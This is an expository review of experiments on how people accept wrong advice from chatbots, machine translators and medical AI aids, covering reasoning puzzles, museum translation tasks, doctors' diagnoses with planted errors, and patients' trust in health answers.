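Someone who hasn't seen a film can't work out the color of a uniform in it just by thinking. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, instead used problems that people could work out for themselves, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

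Across three experiments with 1,372 people, a chatbot was available for most of the problems. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer about half the time and the tempting wrong one otherwise, always with a short explanation. In the first experiment, participants consulted it on just over half of the problems. When they did, they accepted 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, a difference of only 13 percentage points, although they could have caught every wrong answer with a little algebra.

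People's accuracy depended on whether the chatbot was right. Those without it solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with access to it solved 71.0% of the problems where it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% of those where it was set to give the wrong one. Their overall confidence was about 12 points higher than that of people working alone, and it did not fall significantly as they saw more wrong answers.

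The 79.8% figure overstates how much the chatbot changed people's minds, because it gave the wrong answer that people tend to reach unaided, and people working alone got more than half of the problems wrong. Those who chose to consult it were probably also less certain. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of its influence; people gave about 30% fewer correct answers when the advice was wrong.

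In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per problem made people less accurate but did not reliably change how well they told right advice from wrong. The third experiment paid one group for correct answers and told them immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and accepted slightly more of the right advice. Discrimination between right and wrong advice rose from about 8 points to 35.

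That is a much larger improvement than payment alone brought in the film experiments. Part of the difference must be that effort helps more when people can solve the problem. When Marcoccia and colleagues paid people who had no AI, accuracy rose in one experiment and stayed flat in the next two, because trying harder does little to help someone recall a detail they never noticed. Paying users to be careful is therefore likely to work best for those who can verify the suggestions but haven't been doing so.

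In Shaw and Nave's first two experiments, people who trusted AI more followed the chatbot more often, a stronger link than the Bath thesis found for grammar. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed wrong advice less often in the first experiment. The score did not predict following in the second, so general ability, like verbal skill, is not a reliable protection.

### Learning that an adviser is bad

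Shaw and Nave introduced payment and feedback together, so their results cannot show which one mattered. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested feedback separately. Students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the chatbot was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

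In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the student had felt very unsure about. When students saw the correct answer after each conversation, the chatbot persuaded them on this question 95% of the time if it had been right on the first four, and 61% of the time if it had been wrong on all four. It persuaded students who never saw the correct answers about equally often whether it had been right (90%) or wrong (89%).

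These two experiments ran at different times with different students, so Jones and colleagues repeated the comparison with 420 randomly assigned students. They also gave the chatbot a harder task, talking students out of a correct answer that they were 95% sure of on average. With feedback, it succeeded 67% of the time after a good record and 21% after a bad one. Without feedback, it succeeded 38% of the time after a good record and 48% after a bad one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Arguments also helped, as conversations persuaded 42% of students across all conditions, while a bare statement of the answer persuaded 17%.

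This appears to contradict the Bath thesis, in which people sensed an aid's reliability without feedback. Knowledge of the subject probably explains much of the difference. When students in the 420-person experiment discussed questions they were confident about, without feedback, the chatbot persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. On the questions that students in the first experiment were least sure of, it persuaded them 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, not a significant difference. The students could tell good advice from bad when they had something to compare it with, but otherwise they mostly agreed with whatever the chatbot argued.

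The last experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, using adults from an online panel instead of students. Across all conversations, these adults ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with another person 65% of the time. In the final conversation, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood. GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, a smaller gap, although the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant. People who had to defend a wrong answer they had rejected themselves did worst, at 26%. This fits Lange's point that human experts, unlike AI systems, tend to reveal unintentionally when a question is beyond their expertise.

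### How far mostly wrong advice resembles ordinary use

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants in their experiments cannot have been delegating sensibly when they deferred to the advice, because it was usually wrong. But the participants had no way of knowing that, so much of their deference may have been reasonable by the standard that Fok and Weld call "strategy-graded".

Payment made people ask for less advice and answer more accurately, even though the advice had not changed. Some of them must have had doubts or partly remembered the film, and needed a reason to act on that.

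The film experiments are good evidence that people who meet a wrong answer they can't recognise as wrong accept it, feel surer and stop saying "I don't know". The same should happen with ordinary tools, at least for errors that are as hard to spot, because a user who can't tell a wrong answer from a right one has to treat them alike. The results from Jones and colleagues support this, since students who got no feedback did not become warier even after an unbroken run of errors.

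In July 2026, the researchers put the same six questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest one, which asks what car a character drives, but often got the others right. People who deferred to these models would probably have scored higher, not lower, than people without AI.

Shaw and Nave's figures allow a rough estimate of how accurate a chatbot must be for people to do better with it than alone. If it is right with probability *p*, and people keep using it in the same way, they solve 71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*) percent of the problems. This exceeds the 45.8% they solve alone whenever *p* is above 0.36. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, they would solve 67%, but would still accept about four in five of the wrong answers they got when they consulted it.

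Planted errors may also be harder to spot than the average real one. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined a language model's feedback on statistics exams and found two kinds of mistake. Some were obvious, such as bringing birds and fishes into a question about owning dogs or cats. Others were wrong explanations in convincing language, including eight that confused ordinal variables, whose categories have an order, with nominal ones, whose categories do not. The paper did not test students' reactions, but a student would surely notice the irrelevant animals and might well believe the wrong explanation of ordinal variables. Shaw and Nave planted only convincing errors, so users of real tools may accept a smaller share of errors than their participants did.

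Writing tools also differ from these experiments in that they often present many suggestions at once. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) did the same in a classroom activity, where students saw eight suggestions for their own drafts in a single list and chose which ones the AI should carry out. A note below the list warned that AI-generated content can include mistakes. Such a general warning probably does little. Jones and colleagues told their students that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically, but without feedback nine in ten still deferred to it on the question they were unsure about.

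## Experiments on translations read by people who lack the language

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, showed visitors to a language museum the Spanish sentence "Vi una historia cobrar vida" with the English translation "I saw history come to life". The visitors had to choose whether the sentence described a picture of an illuminated open book with silhouettes of animals, trees and people, or one of a screen showing a historical speech. The English suggests the speech, but "una historia" here means "a story", so the right picture was the book.

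The English is a grammatical, familiar phrase that suits a museum, so readers can't detect the mistake from the English alone. Knowing a little Spanish may not help either, because "historia" looks like "history" and so seems to confirm the translation.

Translation researchers distinguish fluency, which is how well a translation reads, from adequacy, which is how much of the original meaning it carries. Readers who don't know the original language can judge fluency directly but can only guess at adequacy.

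### Trust after a bad translation

Neural translation systems, which spread in the mid-2010s, were more fluent than older ones but sometimes produced smooth sentences unrelated to the original. Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, tested whether such sentences damage trust as much as clumsy ones do. They had Americans read five machine-translated news passages and rate their trust in each passage and in the system overall. After each passage, the readers saw a human translation and could revise their ratings. All readers saw good machine translations of the first three passages and the last. For the fourth, 29 readers saw a good translation, 32 saw a clumsy one, and 28 saw one that was fluent but misleading.

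Average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the clumsy passage but by only 0.21 after the misleading one, which was not significantly different from the change in the group that saw a good translation. Martindale and Carpuat had expected the misleading passage to reduce trust the most, since the human translation would show readers that they had been misled. Readers also rated the misleading passage itself no lower after seeing the human version (3.00 before, 3.11 after). Trust recovered after the clumsy passage as soon as readers saw the next good one.

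This was a small pilot with one passage of each kind, and the clumsy one was so garbled that half of the otherwise attentive readers got its meaning wrong. Answers to a question confirmed that all 28 people in the misleading group had taken the wrong meaning from the passage. But Martindale and Carpuat did not check whether those readers understood the human translation or noticed that it contradicted the first translation. With nothing at stake, some may not have compared the two.

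In *Machine Translation Believability*, Martindale, Duh and Carpuat (2021) examined how often wrong translations look right. They defined believability as how likely a translation seems to match the original's meaning to someone who can't understand the original. They had 63 professional translators score 1,976 short segments of TED talks, which neural systems had translated into English from Arabic, Farsi and Korean. The translators first scored fluency and believability from the English alone, then scored adequacy with the source text in view.

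Believability correlated more strongly with fluency (0.94) than with adequacy (0.73). About 22% of the segments that scored below average for adequacy scored above average for believability. In one talk, the speaker explains that a film called "Sputnik" survived a fire because its negative was downtown. One translation, "sputnik was downtown, didn't look, never touched", kept most of the facts but was not believable. Another, "'putnik' was an interactive film", was believable but wrong.

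Readers also used common sense. They rated "We need a human body. We should eat it" as fluent but not believable. But common sense only protects people from errors with absurd meanings, and history coming to life in a museum isn't absurd.

The 22% figure describes old systems, which the researchers chose partly because they expected them to make fluent errors. Current systems make fewer errors but write better, so a larger share of their remaining errors could well look believable.

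### The museum experiment

Xiao and colleagues tested how 452 visitors to Planet Word, a museum in Washington, D.C., used such translations. The visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the museum to find something she had lost. Each visitor read four messages with English translations. For each message, they judged whether the translation seemed correct, unclear or problematic, chose between two pictures, and rated their confidence in their choice. They then learned whether they had chosen correctly. The first and fourth translations were always right, and the second and third were always wrong.

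Each visitor saw one of three kinds of error, assigned at random.

| Kind of error | What the Spanish means | Translation shown | Effect on the choice of picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd English, harmless | I looked at the children's books in the library room | "I looked at the children's bros in the library room" | Still points to the right picture |
| Wrong meaning, harmless | There were several small screens | "There were several girls in glasses" | Still points to the right picture, where the screens happen to show women in glasses |
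| Wrong meaning, harmful | There were several small screens | "There were several girls in glasses" | Points to the wrong picture, which shows a girl in glasses |

Sixty-three visitors said they knew no Spanish, 353 said they knew some, and 36 said they knew it well. Only those who knew it well rated all three kinds of wrong translation lower than correct ones. Visitors who knew some Spanish gave lower ratings to translations in odd English, but not to either kind with the wrong meaning. Those who knew none did not rate any of the errors significantly lower than correct translations, even errors like "bros", which English speakers had spotted when the researchers tested the materials beforehand.

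Picture choices followed a similar pattern. Harmful errors made visitors with no Spanish or some Spanish less accurate, while those who knew Spanish well did about equally well whatever the translation. In the statistical model, a harmful error cut the odds of choosing the right picture to about a ninth, though the effect depended on how much Spanish the visitor knew. At that ratio, someone who would choose correctly 90% of the time with a good translation would do so about 50% of the time with a harmful one. These results can't be converted into a wrong-acceptance rate, because a visitor who ignored the translation and guessed would also choose the wrong picture half the time.

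Visitors' confidence in their choice did not vary significantly with the type of translation error, whatever their level of Spanish. Those who chose the wrong picture because of a mistranslation were therefore about as confident as anyone else.

The 63 people with no Spanish were split across three conditions, so about 21 saw each kind of error, and each of them saw only two errors. A group that small could easily notice some errors without the difference reaching statistical significance. The finding about odd English is the most doubtful, because Martindale and Carpuat's readers reacted strongly to clumsy English, although the English they read was much worse. The visitors were also rating whether a translation was correct, not whether it read well, so someone might recognise "bros" as a slip for "books" and reasonably conclude that the translation had conveyed the meaning.

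The evidence that people miss wrong meanings is much stronger, since the 353 visitors who knew some Spanish missed them too. Only about a dozen people who knew Spanish well saw each kind of error. They clearly noticed the errors, but the experiment could have failed to detect a moderate drop in their accuracy.

At the end, visitors rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to use the translator again. The averages were 2.81 after odd English, 2.90 after harmful errors and 3.00 after harmless wrong meanings. These differences are small, but they make sense, because a visitor who read about girls in glasses, chose the picture with women in glasses and learned that this was correct had good reason to think the translation was good. Feedback on outcomes helped students recognize a bad chatbot in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, but it can also make a wrong translation look right.

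Xiao and colleagues list several limits of their study. The task was a game in which participants had nothing at stake, and people who volunteer for research in a language museum may read more carefully than most. The researchers also created the errors themselves, partly by having language models translate the same sentence in many different ways and partly by misspelling or deleting words in the Spanish. The errors affected half of the translations, and such high rates are usual when errors are planted.

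### Belief or lack of an alternative

Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who didn't know Spanish relied on bad translations because they had no strategy for assessing them, not because they were convinced the translations were right. The visitors' answers give this some support. Those who knew less Spanish were less confident in their choices, and those who encountered harmful errors were more likely to report comparing the Spanish with the English. They seem to have been trying to check the translations, but the comparison did not help them without good Spanish.

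The same visitors, however, rated wrong translations about as highly as right ones, so by that measure they believed both about equally. They probably had mild doubts about everything but couldn't tell which sentences deserved them.

The experiment also gave visitors no way to act on their doubts. Everyone had to choose a picture, and even a visitor who suspected an error would usually do best to follow the English, the only clue they could read. The question about strategy was also limited, offering intuition, comparing the texts or knowledge of Spanish as answers, but not trust in the translator.

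Offering people a better translation should help show whether they rely on the one they have because they believe it or because they have no alternative. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, gave 45 people this option. Participants heard passages in French, read a machine translation, and could give up points to replace any sentence with a professional translation. A separate program then used the finished passage to answer a question. Participants gained points if it answered correctly and lost points if it did not. In 11 of the 16 passages, the machine translation contained an error that would make the program answer wrongly.

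People with intermediate or fluent French became better at choosing which sentences to replace. The 13 people with basic French did not, and tended to use up points replacing more sentences to avoid the penalty. The program answered 64% of this group's questions correctly, close to the 70% for fluent speakers, but the group averaged 39 points, compared with 57 for fluent speakers.

This fits what Xiao and colleagues suspected, because people who could not judge the translations stopped accepting them when they had an alternative. But the evidence is weak. Penalties and frequent errors would make anyone cautious, and two-thirds of the participants had a transcript or highlighted errors. The researchers also adjusted the language groups according to how well people rated translation quality, which itself created some of the link between knowing French and using the system well.

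Incomplete or unnatural English and mistakes from noisy speech or similar-sounding words were among the easiest signs of error for participants to learn. The effect of topic was the hardest. The system did worse on sport than on science, but hardly anyone learned to use this. Han and colleagues suggest that participants found it difficult to recognise a passage's topic.

### Sending a translation you cannot read

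The doctor with the discharge sheet, by contrast, can read the original but not the translation. Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2026) put 174 people in this position in *OUVIA*. Participants recorded requests in English, such as describing symptoms to a pharmacist or booking a taxi, and one of four recent AI systems translated each request into Portuguese, which they could not read. They rated their satisfaction with the translation, how much they trusted it and whether they would use it. Then they learned how well a Portuguese speaker had answered questions about the message, and rated the translation again.

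Average ratings on a five-point scale fell from 4.06 to 3.87 among white Americans, from 3.68 to 3.48 among Black Americans and from 3.76 to 3.35 among Hindi speakers. Attanasio and colleagues think Hindi speakers' ratings fell most because the systems translated their speech less well. If so, these speakers had been overrating worse translations without any way to know it.

The falls look modest, but the ratings also varied more in every group, with the standard deviation rising from about 0.9 to about 1.2. This would happen if people first gave most translations similar, fairly good ratings, and could tell the good ones from the bad only after hearing how the message had come across.

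Being able to read both texts doesn't always solve the problem. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, told 306 people, nearly all native English speakers, that a system had translated English passages into Chinese and back again, but the researchers had prepared the final English in advance. Some people saw a paraphrase that ChatGPT had written to be easy to read, and others saw a version that a researcher had revised to restore lost content. Everyone could see the original on the screen.

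For simple stories, people rated the more faithful version higher, at 5.85 out of 7 compared with 5.27 for the paraphrase. For passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, they rated the two versions almost the same (5.23 and 5.21), although the paraphrase had lost far more of the original wording. The two versions went to different people at different times, and there were only two passages at each level of difficulty, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But users of backtranslation, one of the checking tools Ki and colleagues tested, have to make this kind of comparison.

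### When the other person can reply

People can miss a mistranslation even in conversation, where a confused reply could reveal it. In *Understanding and Being Understood* (Robertson and Díaz, 2022), 19 pairs of people role-played chats through Google Translate, each seeing only the translations of the other's messages. In one chat, a parent told a prospective nanny that a child had a cashew allergy and asked about experience with allergies. The nanny, writing in Igbo, understood from the translation that the child was stubborn and replied "I can handle them". The parent took this as reassurance and moved on. The person playing the nanny said afterwards that he had understood everything, and discovered the mistake only when he saw the transcript.

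Few misunderstandings went completely unnoticed in this way. More often, people noticed that something was wrong but tended to let it pass. Robertson and Díaz counted 60 messages in which people ignored a confusing part, 21 in which they guessed what it meant and 20 in which they asked. Participants took smooth English and an easy back-and-forth as signs that the translations were accurate. They also blamed odd wording on the other person. When the program left a Tagalog phrase meaning "okay" untranslated, one English speaker thought it might be another generation's slang. Museum visitors may have excused "bros" in the same way.

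Longer conversations show a similar tendency. In *Corpus of Cross-lingual Dialogues with Minutes and Detection of Misunderstandings* (2025), annotators found 222 misunderstandings in 14 machine-translated meetings between two people and attributed 36.5% of them to translation errors. The participants acknowledged 57% of all the misunderstandings.

In *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent*, researchers gave machine or professional translations of a booklet about cancer treatment to healthy Bengali or Sylheti speakers in London with limited English. The machine translation contained 11 errors that changed the meaning, and the professional one contained 1. Only 19 of the 121 readers understood what the treatment was meant to achieve, and the type of translation made no difference. This is weak evidence that the extra errors were harmless, because so few readers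 understood even the professional version that a worse one could hardly lower the score.

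## Experiments on medical advice with planted errors

A doctor who gets a wrong diagnosis from an AI system can check it against the symptoms, the test results and years of training, while the museum visitors who knew no Spanish had almost nothing to check a translation against. Doctors given wrong advice catch many of the planted errors, but they still do clearly worse than doctors given correct advice.

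### Doctors with errors in ChatGPT's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan and was later published in *NEJM AI*. All 44 doctors in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on using language models, which included evaluating their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional reference sources and, if they wanted, ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For 22 of the doctors, the recommendations contained no errors. For the other 22, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six. The registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but identifiable by a trained doctor.

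Three other doctors, who didn't know which group they were grading, scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps proposed. The group given advice with errors averaged 73.3% and the other group 84.9%, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases in the group given errors and 90.5% in the other, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

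Those averages cover all six cases, although only three had bad advice. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases where they appeared. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the drop among those who read the bad advice was probably nearer 40 points.

The trial's main results don't include how often doctors accepted wrong advice, but the first-choice diagnoses give a rough upper limit. On the same assumption, doctors still put the right diagnosis first in 54% to 62% of the cases with bad advice, depending on whether one uses the adjusted difference. They therefore accepted the planted error in at most about 46% of those cases. That is well below the 80% for people who consulted Shaw and Nave's chatbot on reasoning problems, but the 46% figure includes doctors who never looked at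 the advice.

### What a group without AI would have shown

The comparison group received correct advice rather than no advice, so the 14-point gap combines the harm from the errors with the help that the other group missed. On the three flawed cases, the gap runs from about 85% with correct advice to about 57% with wrong advice. How much of it is harm from the errors depends on how the doctors would have done without AI.

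| Score with no AI (assumed) | Gain from right advice | Loss from wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0 points | 28 points |
| 71% | 14 points | 14 points |
| 57% | 28 points | 0 points |

All three rows fit the published results. Another trial by the same team did include doctors without AI. According to the team's university, LUMS in Lahore, the 58 doctors in that trial had the same amount of training, and those with GPT-4o scored 71% on average, compared with 43% for those with conventional online resources, also a gap of 28 points. Taken at face value, that result would put the planted-error trial in the bottom row, where doctors with wrong advice do no worse than doctors with no advice.

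The match is a coincidence, because the two trials had different doctors and tested different things. The bottom row is hard to believe, since it would mean that the errors led hardly any doctors away from a diagnosis they would have reached alone. The middle row is quite possible. In that case the gain and the loss cancel out, so the group with errors in half its advice would have done about as well overall as doctors without AI.

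The right comparison depends on the decision. A hospital that already uses ChatGPT and wants to know how much harm an error does needs the comparison with correct advice. A hospital deciding whether to allow ChatGPT needs a comparison with a group that doesn't use it, and a more realistic error rate than three in six. Rodman and Zwaan argue for something like the second comparison in a 2026 article that *Human AI dyads need new evaluation models* summarises. They want researchers to test whether a doctor and an AI system together reason better than the doctor alone.

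Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu made a separate objection in a reply to the trial: wrong information from any source harms reasoning. If so, the doctors might have done just as badly with errors from a colleague or a textbook, and their lower scores do not show that they are especially prone to trust machines.

In 2021 Gaube and colleagues gave 265 doctors chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts had written all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Wrong advice made the doctors less accurate whichever label it carried. This included the radiologists, even though they rated advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from AI.

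The reply is convincing about the cause, but it does less to address the practical worry, because a doctor can ask a chatbot, unlike a colleague, about every patient. It also doesn't explain why people who could have caught the errors didn't.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, come closer to that question because they showed doctors evidence that contradicted the AI system. The system had wrongly sorted patients into two groups. In the first experiment, a treatment worked moderately and equally well for both groups. In the second, it worked for neither. The doctors trusted the system's classification both times despite this evidence, and in the second experiment they didn't realise that the treatment was useless. This is automation bias in the narrow sense that Jovchevski and colleagues prefer. But the study had no matching group that got the same classification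 from a person, so Zwaan and her co-authors could make the same objection to it.

### Explanations of a wrong diagnosis

An explanation might help doctors catch errors by showing them that the system relied on irrelevant information, as when a lung-cancer program highlights a spot outside the lung. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 457 American hospital clinicians, who read descriptions of patients with breathing failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased, such as one that predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. For biased models, the map highlighted irrelevant areas.

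AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI, 61.7% with a biased model, and 63.9% with a biased model and its heat map. The improvement of about two points with the heat map was not statistically significant. Because the experiment included a baseline without AI, the 11-point fall shows that the biased model made clinicians less accurate than they were alone, rather than just failing to help them.

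The heat maps did little to expose the biased models, even to people who read X-rays at work. To spot the bias, a clinician has to look at the map, work out what the highlighted area means and then decide that the model is wrong rather than picking up something subtle. This fits Fok and Weld's view that obviously wrong explanations seldom stop people from following bad advice.

Explanations in words have had more varied effects. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), 101 radiologists made 2,020 assessments of cases with images, and the experiment varied how a language model explained its suggestion. Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy most, according to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, an article about the experiment. Surprisingly, a differential diagnosis, which lists several diseases that could fit, made the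 radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice, even though it looks like the more cautious format. One possible reason is that a radiologist can check each step of an argument against the image, while a list of plausible diseases gives them less to check and makes the first one look carefully chosen.

Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 153 primary care doctors and 623 members of the public on pictures of skin conditions. The doctors had to suggest which diseases a picture might show. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that they were most accurate when they saw only the system's prediction, with no explanation, and that explanations from a language model helped them least. Wrong advice did not lower their accuracy, even when it came with a persuasive reason, according to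 Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department.

That seems to contradict Qazi and Jabbour. The task may explain some of the difference. Naming a skin disease from a picture is hard for doctors who aren't dermatologists, and if they often get it wrong without help, wrong advice can't lower their accuracy much. But medical students doing the same task deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than the doctors did, so experience must have protected the doctors to some extent.

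The doctors also deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own opinion, particularly if a language model had explained it. In nearly all the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, so the results may understate how much people defer to tools that show their suggestions immediately.

### Trainees and less experienced doctors

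The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) has the clearest figures on the effect of experience. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that each experience group rated correctly.

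| Radiologists' experience | Correct, right suggestion | Correct, wrong suggestion | Highest possible wrong-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 80% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 75% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 55% |

The last column counts everyone who rated the mammogram incorrectly. Some of them will have chosen a wrong category other than the one suggested, so the true rates of following the suggestion are lower. Still, a radiologist has to reject a wrong suggestion to rate the mammogram correctly, and very experienced radiologists gave correct ratings after wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. When the suggestion was right, the three groups were almost equally accurate.

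Other evidence is mostly consistent with this. A review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to check independently. Zewe reports that in the skin-disease experiment, the people who did worst without AI deferred to it most.

Inexperience seems to make people accept wrong advice more often, at least for medical images. Verbal skill made no difference to how often Galletta's students accepted Word's false alarms, but even the weaker writers knew enough to reject most of them. A new radiologist, by contrast, may look at a mammogram for a long time without seeing what an expert sees.

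A higher wrong-acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean that someone is using the system worse. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* describes an experiment by Tschandl and colleagues (2020) in which clinicians with AI support were more accurate than either clinicians or the AI alone. *Man, Machine, or Both?* adds that the least experienced clinicians gained the most. A beginner who is wrong more often than the system has good reason to follow it, but will then accept its errors too. Tschandl and colleagues also found that a faulty system misled clinicians at every level, including experts.

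Experts may also reject errors partly because they reject a lot of advice. Medical Economics reports that people tend to override algorithmic advice even when told it is more accurate than they are, and that this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors. An expert who rejected all advice would never accept a wrong suggestion, but only because they weren't distinguishing right suggestions from wrong ones. The very experienced radiologists don't seem to have done this, since they scored 82% when the suggestions were right. But they might have scored that without any suggestions, and comparing their scores with right and wrong suggestions can't rule this out.

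### Medical students

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, gave 25 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam to 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main hospital placements. Students at this stage know medical vocabulary but have diagnosed few real patients. A third of the students saw no explanation, a third saw correct AI explanations, and a third saw misleading ones that often started from accurate facts but reached a false conclusion.

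In a news report on the trial, Solan (2026) gives the scores as 21% with no explanation, 23% with correct explanations and 9% with misleading ones. In the misleading group, 70% of the wrong answers, or about 64% of all answers, were the option the explanation supported. Students without explanations chose the same options about 20% of the time, so the misleading explanations caused most of the wrong acceptances.

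On the items with the most persuasive explanations, 82% of students who saw the explanation picked the option it promoted, compared with 18% of students who saw no explanation. On items with less persuasive explanations, the figures were 42% and 23%. Seeing any explanation, right or wrong, raised average confidence from about 1.4 to 1.9 on a three-point scale. Students who saw correct explanations were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, but those who saw misleading explanations were about equally confident in both.

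Teng and colleagues conclude that AI falsehoods harm novices more than correct guidance helps them. The misleading explanations clearly did harm, but the evidence that correct guidance helps less is weak. Students given correct explanations scored 23%, although copying the answers from those explanations would have earned them 100%. Students are unlikely to have followed false explanations most of the time and ignored true ones, unless the true ones pointed less plainly to an answer. The 21% score without help is also about what guessing would give on questions with five options. Students at that level had little accuracy to lose, so the fall to 9% comes from explanations that steered them away from answers they might have guessed.

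In the editorial *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), Ong and colleagues contrast the trial with a study of 372 senior students who used AI tools under supervision on hospital placements. Students who used the tools more later reported better knowledge of AI, which was associated with higher scores for critical thinking. Ong and colleagues suggest that supervision and active work on real cases might explain the different results. The results could also differ because the senior students rated themselves, whereas students in the trial had their answers marked.

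A second experiment with students had a better result. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), Hayden, Blanco and colleagues gave 185 second-year students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then a case to diagnose. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, got worse for 26 and stayed the same for 94. The students who were least accurate at first improved most.

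Students who improved and students who got worse both rated the chatbot as more influential than students who did neither. Hayden and colleagues take this as a sign that students could not reliably tell helpful influence from harmful. The ratings are weak evidence for that, because a student who has just changed their ranking after talking to a chatbot will naturally say it influenced them, even if they don't believe the change was an improvement. The large gains among weak students should also be discounted somewhat, because anyone who does badly on a first attempt has more room to improve, and no group tried again without AI.

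Hayden and colleagues do not report planting any errors, which probably explains why more than twice as many students gained as lost. The same is true of a tool that detects fractures in children's X-rays. According to *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, inexperienced residents were right about 87% of the time alone. With the tool, they corrected a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of all patients and dropped a right one in 1.5%. These figures show a net benefit, but if the tool made few errors, residents could have accepted nearly all of them and still produced similar figures.

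### Patients and the public

Many people with no medical training use chatbots for health advice. One in three did so in a poll by KFF, an American health-policy organisation, according to Digital Health Insights. Some of them, like the person with chest pain, will have no one else to ask at the time.

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed people health questions from an online forum, each with one answer written by either a doctor or GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Four doctors had sorted GPT-3's answers into high and low accuracy. In one experiment, 96 people judged whether each answer was valid without knowing who had written it. They accepted 95% of GPT-3's high-accuracy answers, 87% of its low-accuracy answers and 81% of the answers written by doctors. They were about equally inclined to follow the advice in all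 three groups, with ratings of 4.00, 3.85 and 3.68 on a five-point scale.

The eight-point gap shows that participants barely distinguished good AI answers from bad ones. But the 87% acceptance rate for bad answers includes some that were doubtful rather than wrong, because an answer counted as low accuracy if most of the doctors' ratings were "maybe" or worse. The doctors also knew that they were rating AI. When three of them also rated answers written by doctors, they scored the AI's much lower, while six other doctors who didn't know the source saw no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the bad answers that participants accepted may therefore have been more accurate than their ratings suggested. Calling an answer valid in a survey also doesn't mean that someone would act on it.

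In their skin-disease experiment, Xu and colleagues asked members of the public to decide whether a mole was cancerous. Columbia DBMI reports that a language model's explanation raised their accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong, the largest change in each direction of any type of explanation. People also found vague or generic explanations more convincing, and were more confident in their wrong answers when a language model had helped them.

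With those effects, the AI has to be right at least 62% of the time (21 in 34) to do the public more good than harm. The AI in the experiment was right more often than that, so people were more accurate with it than without it. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told Zewe that people improved because they relied on the model more, and that the team had been able to train very good models for the task. The same people would do badly with a poor model, and they would have no obvious way to tell that it was poor.

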